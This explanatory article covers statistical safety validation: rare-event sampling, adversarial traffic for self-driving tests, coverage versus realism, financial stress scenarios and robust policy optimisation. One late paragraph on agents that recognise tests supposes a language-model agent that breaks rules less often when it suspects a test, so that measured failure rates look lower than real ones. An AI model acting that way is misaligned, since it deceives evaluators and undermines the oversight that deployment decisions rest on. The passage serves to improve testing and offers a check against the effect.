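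The proposal can also change at every step of a run. If P_fail(s) is the probability of eventual failure from state s, the ideal choice is to draw each disturbance x with probability

q(x | s) = p(x | s) × P_fail(s′)/P_fail(s),

where s′ is the state that x leads to. The weight at each step is then P_fail(s)/P_fail(s′). Multiplied along a failing run, these fractions cancel except for the probability of failure from the starting state, so every failure again has the same weight. The tester has to approximate P_fail, for example with a rougher version of the dynamic programming that produced the policy. Corso's thesis, *Algorithms for black-box safety validation* (2021), found this more efficient than ordinary importance sampling in small grid worlds and driving scenarios, but warns that a large number of states may limit it.

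Multilevel splitting avoids choosing a proposal by breaking a rare failure into a chain of less rare events. The tester runs 1,000 encounters and keeps the 100 with the smallest miss distances. The tester then copies these, slightly changes their disturbances to get 1,000 new encounters, and repeats the process until the remaining runs are collisions. If a tenth of the runs pass each of five levels, the estimated collision probability is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. This takes several thousand runs, plus any extra runs needed to make the small changes, while direct sampling would need ten million to see 100 collisions. Splitting works less well when the miss distance is a poor guide to how close a run is to failure.

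### Traffic trained to cause crashes

A road test involves many vehicles making decisions several times a second. If the tester changed all their behaviour at every step, thousands of weights would multiply together and a few runs could dominate the estimate. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) changed the behaviour of only selected vehicles at selected moments. All other traffic behaved as it did in recorded data, so its weight was 1.

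The researchers trained a neural network to decide when a vehicle should make a dangerous move and with what probability. Crashes are so rare that nearly all the training data would have been uninformative, so they used only moments when a crash was possible. On a two-lane motorway, this removed 99.78% of the time steps. They rewarded the network for reducing the variance of the final estimate, not for causing crashes. This matters because one version of the training raised the crash rate sharply but still produced an environment that underestimated the risk.

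They measured the speed-up by the number of tests needed to pin the crash rate down to within 30%.

| Setting | Tests in natural traffic | Tests with trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 |
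| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 |

The best check of the weighting comes from the 400 m motorway. Feng and colleagues simulated 234 million drives in natural traffic and 3.15 million with trained traffic. The raw crash rates were 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ and 3.21 × 10⁻³ per drive, so crashes were about 20,000 times as frequent with trained traffic. After weighting, the two sets of results agreed within the precision of the estimates, including for separate types of crash.

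That precision was limited because 234 million drives at the natural rate contain only about 37 crashes. Those 37 give the true rate to within about 27% at 90% confidence, and the rate for any one type of crash less precisely. The check rules out a large bias but could miss an error of 10 or 20%. The speed-up also counts only the tests, not the computing needed to train the network, although the same trained traffic gave a similar speed-up on a second driving model without retraining.

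The test-track figures have weaker support because there was no direct result to compare the estimate with. The tests used real cars in simulated traffic and covered 156 laps. Nobody can drive a real car through 25 million laps, so the baseline must come from a calculation or a simulation.

The 2026 study applied a related method to Autoware.Universe on a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility. About 3,500 laps took 936 hours of computing and gave an estimated 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. Liu and colleagues say the method speeds up testing by orders of magnitude, but they rely on earlier work for this instead of a new comparison. A direct check would have taken much less computing than in 2023, because at about one crash every 330 miles, about 33,000 simulated miles of natural traffic would produce 100 crashes.

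Liu and colleagues compared their traffic model with real crash data. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the recorded 3.00. But the team had tuned the probabilities of human errors, such as failing to notice a nearby vehicle, until the simulated crashes matched real statistics. The close match shows that the tuning worked, but it is weak evidence that the traffic would also behave realistically around a self-driving car. The team also gave the self-driving software the true positions of other road users, so its crash rate excludes crashes caused by failing to detect them.

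One of the test's most useful results did not depend on weights. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, the car sometimes planned a new path and then got stuck. The team reported the fault, and Autoware's developers fixed it without needing to know how often it would happen on real roads.

### When P is wrong or zero

Errors in P carry over into every weighted estimate, and more runs do not remove them. In the earlier example, if difficult encounters make up one in 300 instead of one in 1,000, the collision rate is 0.0013 instead of 0.0004. The calculated relative error would still be 2%, because it measures only random sampling variation. Errors also multiply along a run. If the modeled probability of each disturbance is 10% too high, the modeled probability of a 20-step path is 6.7 times its true value.

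Both of the textbook's collision estimates use a distribution P chosen for convenience, in which all starting altitudes and vertical rates within the range are equally likely, so neither estimate describes a real airspace. With the same policy, starting 20 seconds before the aircraft meet instead of 40 raises the collision rate from 0.03% to about 0.5%, if the 246 collisions in the 20-second test came from 50,000 runs.

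A model built from recordings is better but still weak in the situations where failures tend to occur. The US encounter model contains too many slow-closing encounters, which would inflate their contribution to an estimated risk by about 65%. The weight it gives to any failure involving manoeuvres missing from the radar data is also set partly by convention. Models of driving have similar problems. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) identifies biases in how existing crash simulations represent drivers' behaviour, vehicles' motion and the mix of situations, and proposes using records of real crashes to guide the simulated traffic.

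When P is doubtful, the tester can set a limit on the collision rate and solve for P. If a policy collides in 40% of encounters in some category, that category adds less than one collision per million encounters as long as it makes up fewer than 2.5 encounters per million. Radar data may be enough to show whether the category is that rare, even if they are too sparse to give its exact frequency.

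Another option is to leave probability out. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes measuring what share of possible scenarios is dangerous for a given vehicle. This doesn't require large amounts of traffic data, but a scenario that might never happen counts the same as one that happens daily. As the paper points out, weighting each scenario by its probability would turn this measure into the crash rate.

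Those weights remove the most extreme stress scenarios from a risk estimate. If two aircraft converge at climb rates that no aircraft can reach, P(τ) is zero and so is the weight. The estimated collision rate is therefore the same whether a policy causes a collision in every such encounter or in none.

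## Coverage against realism

A scenario with zero probability adds nothing to a risk estimate, but the tester still has to decide whether to run it. In the textbook problem, a level aircraft needs 12.5 seconds to climb clear of an intruder at its own altitude. Suppose the advisory always comes 25 seconds before the two would meet. If the tester varies the pilot's delay from 0 to 10 seconds, no runs end in a collision. If the range is 0 to 20 seconds, 37.5% of evenly spaced runs do, because any delay above 12.5 seconds leaves too little time to climb. Those runs reveal a problem only if a pilot might really take more than 12.5 seconds to respond.

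Widening a parameter's range keeps all the old scenarios and adds new ones further from normal operation, so it can only add possible failures. With a fixed number of runs, it also leaves fewer tests for ordinary conditions. Doubling the range of each of six parameters makes the space 64 times as large, so if the tester spreads 1,000 runs evenly over it, only about 16 fall in the original space.

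### Measuring coverage

Coverage is how much of the space of possible scenarios a set of tests has examined. The simplest way to measure it is to divide each parameter into a few ranges, list every pairing of ranges from two different parameters, and calculate the share of those pairings that the tests include.

Corso and colleagues describe two coverage measures based on distance and volume. Dispersion is the radius of the largest ball that fits in the space without containing a test, so it measures the biggest gap. Star discrepancy is the largest difference between the share of tests in a region and that region's share of the space. The usual version considers only boxes that start at one corner of the space. Lower values of both measures indicate better coverage.

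Suppose a tester has two parameters, such as pilot delay and climb rate, each scaled from 0 to 1, and can run only four tests. The table compares three ways of placing the tests.

| Values used for each parameter | Pairings of low and high covered | Dispersion | Star discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 and 0.75 (spread out) | 4 of 4 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 0.125 and 0.375 (all low) | 1 of 4 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
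| 0.45 and 0.55 (all near the middle) | 4 of 4 | 0.64 | 0.70 |

For the spread-out tests, the box from (0, 0) to (0.75, 0.75) contains all four tests but only 56% of the area, so the discrepancy is 0.44. The tests near the middle cover every pairing, so a tester who reported only the pairings would claim full coverage even though no test comes near an extreme. Measuring dispersion would reveal this gap, because the corners of the square are 0.64 from the nearest test.

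Dispersion is difficult to compute with many parameters, and a single remote gap can determine the result. Corso and colleagues therefore also give an averaged version. The tester lays a grid with spacing δ over the space, measures the distance from each grid point to the nearest test, and counts any distance above δ as δ. Coverage is then

C = 1 − (average distance)/δ,

which reaches 1 when there is a test at every grid point. But averaging can hide large gaps. On a grid of nine points with a spacing of 0.5, the spread-out tests and the all-low tests both score 0.29. The all-low tests gain from being very close to four of the grid points, and the cap limits how much they lose for the other five.

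Long encounters have too many possible sequences of disturbances to cover, so a tester can instead measure how much of the state space the simulation visits. Much of that space may be unreachable. If the disturbances can take the system to only a tenth of it, coverage will never get far above 10%, and a tester waiting for 90% will never finish. Corso and colleagues report that a tester can instead track how much each new test adds to coverage and stop when the gain becomes small. But a small gain can mean either that the tests have reached all the states they can or that the search keeps returning to the same parts of the space, as adaptive stress testing tends to do.

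All these measures depend on the limits the tester sets for the scenario space. Perfect coverage of delays up to 10 seconds gives no information about a delay of 13 seconds.

### Measuring realism

Realism is how closely a scenario matches what could happen in operation. The least controversial test is whether the scenario is physically possible. Aircraft have a maximum climb rate, for example, and tyres have a maximum grip, which rules out the simulated stunt car's sideways acceleration of 4.9 g. But this test excludes very little. It still allows a scenario in which a pilot deliberately steers towards another aircraft, because that is physically possible.

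Likelihood is a finer measure. It is the scenario's probability, or probability density, under the tester's disturbance model. According to the Stanford AI Lab post, that model comes from either expert knowledge or real-world data, so the likelihood is only as reliable as that knowledge or data.

A tester can also measure how close a scenario is to recorded behaviour. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, use the Mahalanobis distance for this purpose in finance. If r is the list of values in the scenario, μ is the list of averages, and Cov is the covariance matrix, which records how much the values vary and how they move together, then

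Maha(r) = √[(r − μ)ᵀ Cov⁻¹ (r − μ)].

With one parameter, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. With several, it also accounts for correlation. Suppose airspeed and climb rate have a correlation of 0.8. A scenario in which both are two standard deviations above average has a distance of 2.1. If airspeed is two standard deviations above average and climb rate is two below, the distance is 6.3, because the two usually rise and fall together.

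A parameter sweep that changes one parameter and leaves the rest at their usual values can make its scenarios stranger than they need to be. Suppose a tester sets the airspeed four standard deviations above average and leaves the climb rate at its average. The same formula gives a distance of 6.7. Raising the climb rate to 3.2 standard deviations above average, the value that normally goes with that airspeed, cuts the distance to 4. Breuer and colleagues prove that, once the tester has fixed some of the values, setting the others to the values that normally go with them gives the most plausible scenario, provided the data follow an elliptical distribution, a common family that includes the Gaussian.

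The Mahalanobis distance works poorly when the data form separate groups. Air traffic procedures often keep aircraft either 500 ft or 1,000 ft apart vertically. If the records were split evenly between the two, the average would be 750 ft, so a 750 ft gap would have a Mahalanobis distance of zero even though no recorded aircraft had flown it. Measuring the distance to the nearest recorded encounter would avoid this mistake.

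### The case for going past the realistic

The Überlingen collision of 1 July 2002 shows how these measures can give different results. One crew descended despite a TCAS advisory to climb. The descent was physically ordinary, and it was consistent with recorded behaviour, since Kochenderfer and colleagues point out that radar data show pilots do not always behave as the TCAS logic assumes. But TCAS used a deterministic model in which pilots always follow their advisories, so the descent had a probability of zero in that model.

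The model also explains why the failure was so serious. TCAS units coordinate their advice because differences between their sensors could otherwise lead both to advise a climb. But coordination works only if both crews obey. If one crew obeys and the other does the opposite of what it is told, both aircraft climb or both descend. At Überlingen, safety then depended on TCAS reversing its advice, which its logic did not allow.

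A tester who judged realism by the designers' assumptions would have discarded this scenario. This is the main argument for testing scenarios that seem unrealistic. The policy and the judgement of realism usually come from the same data and experts. If the data omit some kind of behaviour, the policy is unprepared for it, and testers who filter for realism remove the tests that would reveal the problem.

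Pilots could disobey an advisory, and there was evidence that they sometimes did. Überlingen therefore supports testing scenarios outside the planning model's assumptions, but it does not show that much can be learned from physically impossible aircraft behavior. The separate argument for those scenarios is that exaggerating a failure can make its cause easier to see.

Records also describe the past. In 2012, Kochenderfer and colleagues expected satellite navigation to let aircraft fly closer together and collision avoidance to spread to small aircraft and drones. Encounters that would be ordinary in that airspace might have looked unrealistic compared with the radar data of the time. Breuer and colleagues see the same danger in banking, where sticking to historical experience can hide plausible, harmful scenarios that have not happened yet.

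The article's own example illustrates how hard this is to avoid. In its statistical model, a 3% fall in GDP over a year is a 5.42-standard-deviation event. With a Gaussian distribution, a fall that large would happen about once in 30 million years. The euro area's economy shrank by more than 4% in 2009, the year the article appeared.

### The case against

Engineers have less reason to trust a simulator the further a scenario is from normal conditions. They fit tyre or pilot models to measurements from a limited range, and the simulator extrapolates outside it. A search for failures makes this problem worse because it rewards finding a fault in the simulator as much as finding one in the policy. Even a simple grid of scenarios can run into simulator faults, as probably happened in the stunt-driving trials with the 0.5-second wait.

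Engineers then have to work out which failures matter. If examining each one takes two hours and only one in twenty could really happen, finding each realistic failure takes 40 hours on average. Breuer and colleagues describe the awkward position of managers who have to decide whether to act on an alarming result from a highly implausible scenario. They also warn that such scenarios can damage the credibility of the whole exercise. That may matter more than the wasted hours if people start to ignore the plausible results too.

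Acting on an unrealistic failure can make a system worse in ordinary use. In collision avoidance, guarding against sudden manoeuvres generally means more alerts, and TCAS already issued many unnecessary ones. Kochenderfer and colleagues report that in some situations more than 80% of TCAS alerts came during normal procedures with no collision risk. They do not attribute those alerts to stress testing, but with so many already, designers were reluctant to add more. Pilots may also become confused or stop trusting the system if it reverses its instructions for no obvious reason. Demanding more separation leads to larger manoeuvres, which can bring the aircraft into conflict with a third one.

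### Simulated failures on a test track

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) measured how often simulated failures recur in reality. The researchers tested a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system. The car had to turn right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed the road, stopped partway, and then walked on. The junction is at the GoMentum Station test site in California, and the researchers built a digital copy of it from laser scans and photographs.

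The simulations varied how long the pedestrian waited before setting off (7 to 15 seconds), how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating (4 to 7 m), and how long the hesitation lasted (1 to 3 seconds). A run was unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the centre of the pedestrian. Of 1,294 runs, 2% were unsafe.

The researchers could not repeat all of these on the track, because about eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day to complete around 25 runs. So they chose seven cases and ran each several times with a pedestrian dummy on a motorised platform.

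| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

One of the five unsafe runs in the first row was a collision. The simulator was clearly informative, since a difference as large as 5 in 8 against 1 in 15 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if all the runs were independent. But eight runs are too few to establish a recurrence rate. The 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 91%, and repeated runs of the same case are not fully independent.

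The causes of failure were less consistent than the outcomes. In one track run of an unsafe case, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second, and the car inched forward and hit the dummy. In another run of the same case, the researchers blamed the planning software, which in failures of this type switched between giving way and trying to pass first. Of the six unsafe track runs, they attributed four to planning, one to detection, and one to a wrong prediction that the pedestrian would walk around the car. They did not report the causes of the simulated failures, so the study shows that the same conditions were unsafe in simulation and on the track, but not that the same fault was responsible. A developer who plans to fix a fault found in simulation needs evidence that the fault also occurs on the track.

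One case that was safe in simulation produced an unsafe run on the track. In simulation, the car stayed 5.85 m from the pedestrian. On the track, it stayed about as far away in two of the three runs but came within 1.94 m in the other. A team that tested only its simulated failures on the track would have missed this.

To investigate the gap, Fremont and colleagues took four track runs, measured what the pedestrian dummy had done, and simulated each run again five times. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch between two paths and counts an error of one metre or one second as 1. The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11, and the repeated simulations differed from each other by 1.1 to 3.7. Because the simulator was deterministic, the variation between simulations must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. A single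 simulated run therefore does not reliably show whether a case is safe, and the researchers suggest that cases with consistent simulated results are more likely to repeat on the track.

These results probably overstate how well failures from an extreme stress test would transfer, because a hesitating pedestrian is an ordinary event and the simulator was a detailed copy of one junction. The researchers also took their two unsafe cases from the main cluster, because some of the other simulated failures involved long starting delays that were harder to reproduce with the track equipment.

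The 2026 stunt-driving study is a newer but much smaller comparison. Its two turns with a real car tested only conditions where the simulator predicted success, so they do not show how many of the study's 957 simulated failures would happen on a real road.

### The worst case within a bound

One way to combine severity and realism is to set a limit on implausibility and search for the worst scenario inside it. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, requires stress scenarios to be plausible and severe, and to suggest ways of reducing risk. Breuer and colleagues turn this into an optimisation problem:

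minimise expected profit(r), subject to Maha(r) ≤ k.

The tester chooses k. A larger value allows more severe scenarios but makes them less plausible.

Their example is a bank that has lent €10,000 to each of 100 borrowers, either in euros or in Swiss francs. The scenarios vary GDP, interest rates and the exchange rate. The researchers picked one scenario by hand, the 3% fall in GDP, and then searched for the worst scenario at the same distance, 5.42. The table gives the bank's expected profit in euros on loans to its riskier borrowers.

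| Loans | Expected conditions | GDP falls by 3% | Worst case at the same distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| In euros | 16,000 | 14,249 | 13,291 |
| In Swiss francs | 16,001 | 15,950 | −98,101 |

The main danger to the loans in francs is a sharp rise in the franc, which increases what the borrowers owe in euros and causes many of them to default. The resulting loss is larger than the €80,000 of capital that the bank has to hold against the loans. The recession barely affects these loans, so a bank that tested only for a recession would think they were safe.

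The choice of k can change which scenario is worst, as well as how bad it is. For loans in francs to safer borrowers, the worst scenario within a distance of 4 is a fall in the franc, which slightly reduces the euro value of the bank's margin and leaves a profit of €13,859. Within a distance of 6, the worst scenario is a rise in the franc, with a loss of €135,203. A bank that considered only scenarios within a distance of 4 would protect itself against a fall in the franc and overlook the larger danger from a rise.

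The search also helps identify which factors cause the loss. Breuer and colleagues change one factor at a time to its worst-case value and calculate how much of the total loss this produces. For the riskier borrowers at a distance of 4, the exchange rate alone accounts for 65.3% of the loss, and the foreign interest rate and GDP together account for 0.5%. The remaining third appears only when the factors change together, so testing each factor separately would miss it.

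Defining the limit by distance instead of probability keeps irrelevant factors from increasing the maximum loss. An earlier method searched the region that contained 95% of the probability. Breuer and colleagues cite a case in which two analysts applied it to the same bonds, one describing interest rates with 150 factors and the other with 310. The second analyst's maximum loss was 1.4 times as large. With Gaussian factors, this happens because the 95% region has to extend to a distance of 13.4 with 150 factors and 18.8 with 310, which is 1.4 times as far. A fixed distance removes this effect because irrelevant factors can stay at their average values without reducing how far the others can move.

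A distance limit can exclude ordinary scenarios when each scenario is a long sequence of disturbances. If an encounter contains 100 independent Gaussian disturbances, their squares add up to about 100 in an ordinary run, so the encounter's distance is about 10. A limit of 6 would exclude almost every encounter the model generates. The search could still find a path with a few large disturbances and no others, but that path would be unnaturally smooth. It makes more sense to apply the limit to a few meaningful quantities, such as the pilot's delay and the intruder's climb rate, and let the model draw the rest at random.

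Testers can also start from a failure and search for the most plausible scenario that causes it. This is called reverse stress testing in finance, and adaptive stress testing does the same for collisions. Limiting how far scenarios can depart from normal conditions suits designers who have decided how far from normal the policy must work, but reverse stress testing is more useful when they don't know where the failures begin.

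### Keeping generated traffic realistic

A search can also include both aims in one score. Corso and colleagues give an example in which the search minimises

c(x) − λp(x),

where c(x) is lower for scenarios closer to failure, p(x) is the scenario's likelihood, and λ sets how much likelihood counts. The tester can add another term that rewards scenarios unlike those already tried. This is easier to optimise than a strict limit but gives weaker protection. A large enough gain in severity can make up for any loss of likelihood, so the search may still return something nobody believes.

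Rules can restrict the search further. Corso and colleagues mention work from 2019 that penalised scenarios for breaking constraints, which is useful for making hostile drivers obey traffic laws. This removes many absurd crashes, including some that no policy could avoid. But real drivers run red lights, so a test in which everyone obeys the law would omit some of the situations a self-driving car most needs to handle.

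A generator that learns from recorded traffic can include common traffic violations in realistic proportions. The 2023 motorway tests by Feng and colleagues used such a generator, so the crashes arose from realistic traffic and the tester knew how much the tests had increased the frequency of each dangerous move.

A good probability model does not guarantee good coverage. The diffusion sampler in the 2025 junction tests had a fully specified model of sensor errors but still missed many of the known collisions. The 2026 proposal to guide simulated traffic with crash records addresses a different weakness, the shortage of crashes to learn from in ordinary recordings.

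No generator of this kind solves the problem that Überlingen exposed. If every recorded crew had followed its advisory, a generator that closely copied the recordings would have produced only crews that did the same. It seems sensible to use most tests for scenarios within the limits of the data and keep a smaller share for scenarios that each deliberately break one assumption. These assumptions can come from the planning model, which contains what the designers took for granted.

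### Does the choice of scenarios change the winner?

Arguments about realism matter less if the same policy performs best whichever scenarios the tester chooses. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, tested whether this holds on a standard, simplified problem from water management. A town decides how much pollution to release into a lake each year for 100 years. Releasing more helps the economy, but releasing too much pushes the lake past a threshold from which it recovers slowly.

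The researchers compared 4,611 pollution plans using 300 sets of 20 to 100 scenarios. The scenarios varied five quantities, such as the natural inflow of pollution and the rate at which the lake removes it. Some sets were spread evenly across the possible values, while others clustered around four contrasting futures or ran in a line from the best conditions to the worst. The researchers scored each plan's robustness in eleven ways, including by its average and worst results.

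The robustness scores depended more on how the scenarios were spread than on how many there were, and often differed by more than 10% between two kinds of scenario set. The clustered sets differed most from the others because they missed some levels of performance. The differences were larger for measures of pollution, which change abruptly at the lake's threshold, than for economic benefit, which changes smoothly.

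The rankings were much more stable. McPhail and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares how two scenario sets order each pair of plans. It equals 1 if all the pairs agree and −1 if they all disagree. Most of the correlations were strongly positive. The main exceptions involved unusual scores, such as how lopsided a plan's results were or its best-case reliability. So many plans reached 100% best-case reliability that tiny changes altered their order.

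This is reassuring for a tester who only wants to compare policies, but a high correlation over thousands of plans can hide changes among the top-ranked plans. The 4,611 plans form about 10.6 million pairs, and even with a correlation of 0.9, about 530,000 of those pairs would change order. The study also drew all its scenarios from the same plausible ranges and varied only how the tests covered them, so it doesn't test whether adding unrealistic scenarios would change the ranking.

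McPhail and colleagues describe another study, a comparison of airport plans, that did vary the width. A fixed plan outperformed an adaptive one when the scenarios covered a narrow range of future demand, but the adaptive plan did better when the range was wide. The ranking also changed in the pilot-response tests of collision avoidance logic, where the logic built for fixed delays looked best only when the simulated pilots had fixed delays. Rankings seem most likely to change when one candidate is tuned to expected conditions and another is built to cope with change. The lake plans were more alike, since they all came from optimising for the same reference scenario.

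Scenario choice may matter more when designers use the scenarios to create a policy than when they use them to compare finished ones. Geressu, Siderius and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource developments to climate change scenarios*, found important differences between water projects optimised for different groups of climate scenarios. They note that this matters especially when decision-makers disagree about which scenarios to believe.

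A team could fairly easily test whether realism matters to a particular decision by ranking the policies once with all the scenarios and once without the doubtful ones. If the same policy came first both times, the team could choose it without settling which scenarios were realistic. This test adapts a method proposed in *Subsampling and space-filling metrics to test ensemble size for robustness analysis* (2024), which draws smaller sets from a large collection of scenarios, ranks the policies again with each set, and compares the results with the ranking from a baseline set. The paper demonstrates the method on the Colorado River Basin.

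### Agents that can recognise a test

An implausible scenario can reveal to a language-model agent that it is being tested, and the agent may then behave differently. An aircraft's avoidance logic responds to altitudes and closing speeds in the same way whether they come from sensors or a simulator. An agent that reads emails and files may notice that a company's records are oddly thin, or that a password has turned up just when it is needed. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and 1% of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises half the tests, the measured failure rate is 5.5%. If stranger scenarios raise recognition to 90%, the measured rate falls to 1.9%, although the agent is no safer in use. Widening the range of scenarios could therefore reduce the number of failures found, which cannot happen with a policy that treats tests and real situations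 alike. A tester can check for this effect by running the same task with and without the implausible details and comparing how often the agent breaks the rule.

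## Optimising for extreme cases and what it costs

When a stress test exposes a weakness, designers can add the difficult scenarios to the planning model and optimise the policy again. They can optimise for the worst of several models, train on models drawn at random, or train against an adversary that searches for failures. Any of these can make the policy safer in the added scenarios, but can also make it worse in ordinary use.

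### Robust dynamic programming

Ordinary dynamic programming uses one transition model and one reward function. Robust dynamic programming uses several, numbered by i. *Policy Validation* gives the update as

Uₖ₊₁(s) = maxₐ minᵢ [ Rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ Tᵢ(s′ | s, a) Uₖ(s′) ],

where k counts the updates and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. For each action, the computer works out the value under every model and keeps the lowest. It then selects the action whose lowest value is highest.

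Because the robust update takes the minimum over models at each state and step, it can use a different worst model each time. Suppose a collision happens only if a pilot ignores one advisory and then ignores another. In model A, the pilot ignores the first with probability 30% and the second with probability 10%. In model B, these probabilities are reversed. Both models give a collision probability of 3%, but the robust update combines the 30% from model A with the 30% from model B and gets 9%, three times the risk under either model.

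That pessimism suits a disturbance that can change from one second to the next, such as a gust of wind. It suits an aircraft's acceleration limit less well, because that limit, though possibly unknown, stays much the same throughout an encounter.

*Distributionally Robust Learning* (2021) explains that the underlying assumption, called rectangularity, allows different transition probabilities at every visit to the same state and action. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) points out that this can be very conservative when the same few factors affect many states, and proposes a model in which those factors set all the probabilities. However, *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that rectangular sets are the only ones that work with dynamic programming in full generality, so designers cannot always drop the assumption.

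Designers can at least measure how pessimistic the calculation was by freezing the robust policy and evaluating it in each model separately. In the pilot example, this would give 3% in each model instead of 9%. But the policy may already have become more cautious than either model requires.

### How an impossible model can make a policy worse

Suppose a policy has to choose between alerting early and waiting. The costs below combine the risk of collision with the penalty for alerting.

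| Action | Ordinary model | Extreme model | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert early | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Wait | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Robust optimisation alerts early, because 0.05 is the lower worst-case cost. To minimise expected cost instead, the designer has to give the extreme model a probability, p. Waiting then costs

0.01(1 − p) + 0.20p = 0.01 + 0.19p,

which is more than 0.05 only if p is greater than 0.04/0.19, or about 21%. If the extreme model applies in one encounter in 100, waiting costs 0.0119 on average, and alerting early costs more than four times as much.

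If the extreme model is physically impossible, p is zero. Robust optimisation still selects an early alert, because the minimum over the models ignores their probabilities. With only the ordinary model in the set, it would have selected waiting, at a cost of 0.01. Adding the impossible model therefore makes every real encounter five times as costly without preventing any failure that could occur.

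An impossible model can also make a policy too passive. Suppose that an alert removes a 30% chance of collision in the ordinary model, but in the extreme model a collision is certain whatever the policy does. With the textbook's penalties of 1 for a collision and 0.01 for changing the advisory, the total penalty in the extreme model is 1.01 with an alert and 1.00 without one. The extreme model is the worst case for both actions, so the robust policy avoids the extra 0.01 by not issuing an alert, which leaves a 30% chance of collision in ordinary encounters.

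Some impossible models do no harm. They affect the policy only where they change which action has the best worst case.

Designers can reduce the pessimism by limiting how far the probabilities may shift. If they are confident that the extreme model applies in at most 5% of encounters, the highest expected cost of waiting is 0.0195, so the policy waits. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a common version, which considers every probability distribution within a fixed information-theoretic distance of the ordinary one. The calculation finds the worst of these by multiplying the ordinary probabilities by different factors, so an outcome with a probability of zero stays at zero. This excludes impossible events, but also possible ones that the ordinary model wrongly rules out, such as the crew's descent over Überlingen.

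### Training over randomised models

Many learned policies control systems with too many states for dynamic programming. Designers often train these policies with domain randomisation, which draws new values for physical parameters, such as mass, friction and delay, for each run. The policy has to perform well across the whole range of values.

Training usually optimises the average result over all the models, as *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. This does not specifically protect performance on the worst model. The share of runs that use each model acts as that model's probability, even if the designer doesn't intend it to. In the example above, the policy would learn to wait if 10% of training runs used the extreme model, but to alert early if 30% did.

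If the designer makes half the runs extreme just to give the policy enough practice, those runs will count for too much in training. The importance weights used in risk estimation can correct for this by making each extreme run count for less.

*Physical AI* (2026) warns that very broad randomisation ranges produce cautious policies without fixing the failures seen in deployment. A range that includes the true value can also be of little use if training rarely samples near it. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) adds that implausible combinations of parameters can teach a policy the wrong behaviour. For precise tasks, it advises measuring the important dynamics first, then randomising what remains uncertain.

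*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three ranges for a walking robot. The typical error in forward speed was 0.345 m/s with the narrow range, 0.201 m/s with the reference range and 0.265 m/s with the wide range. The reference range's lower error is unsurprising, because the researchers had adjusted it to balance robustness with accuracy. But the increase from the reference range to the wide range was substantial, at about a third. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated control tasks. Narrow randomisation often performed better than none, but widening it further could reduce the gain, and the best width depended on the task and the algorithm.

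A policy with memory may avoid some of this compromise. If it could work out which model it was in, it would wait in the ordinary one, at a cost of 0.01, and alert early in the extreme one, at a cost of 0.05. In collision avoidance, though, the evidence may come too late, because a system cannot observe that a pilot responds slowly until it has issued an advisory.

### Training against an adversary

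In adaptive stress testing, an adversary searches for failures of a fixed policy, while in adversarial training the policy learns too. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning, a method from 2017, alternates between updating the policy and updating the adversary, keeping the other fixed each time. The adversary applies forces to the robot, and the designer has to limit them. If the limit is too high, the policy trains on disturbances that no controller could overcome. In one test in *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the limit was 5 newtons on the foot of a simulated hopping robot.

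Designers can also collect failures from a search and add them to the training data. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) does this for simulated driving, choosing scenarios that the policy can learn from at its current level. A policy trained only on replayed traffic crashed in 18.65% of normal scenarios and 40.31% of adversarial ones. Training with the new scenarios cut these rates to 11.80% and 31.37%. Solvable scenarios also gave better results than unrestricted ones, probably because the policy can't learn which action is better when every action ends in a crash.

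In this case, training on difficult scenarios also made normal driving safer. This is consistent with the alerting example, where the policy was already optimal for the ordinary model, so any change could only make it worse there. A driving policy that crashes in almost a fifth of normal scenarios is far from optimal, so training on difficult scenarios can improve its performance in both kinds.

### Trade-off curves

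A trade-off curve shows how much of one goal a designer must give up to gain more of another. The textbook plots the probability of collision against the expected number of advisory changes. It sets the penalty for a collision at θ and the penalty for a change at 1 − θ, then optimises a new policy for each value of θ. When θ is close to 1, the policy is very safe but changes its advice often, and as θ approaches 0, the policies stop issuing advisories. The problem's usual penalties, 1 and 0.01, correspond to a θ of about 0.99.

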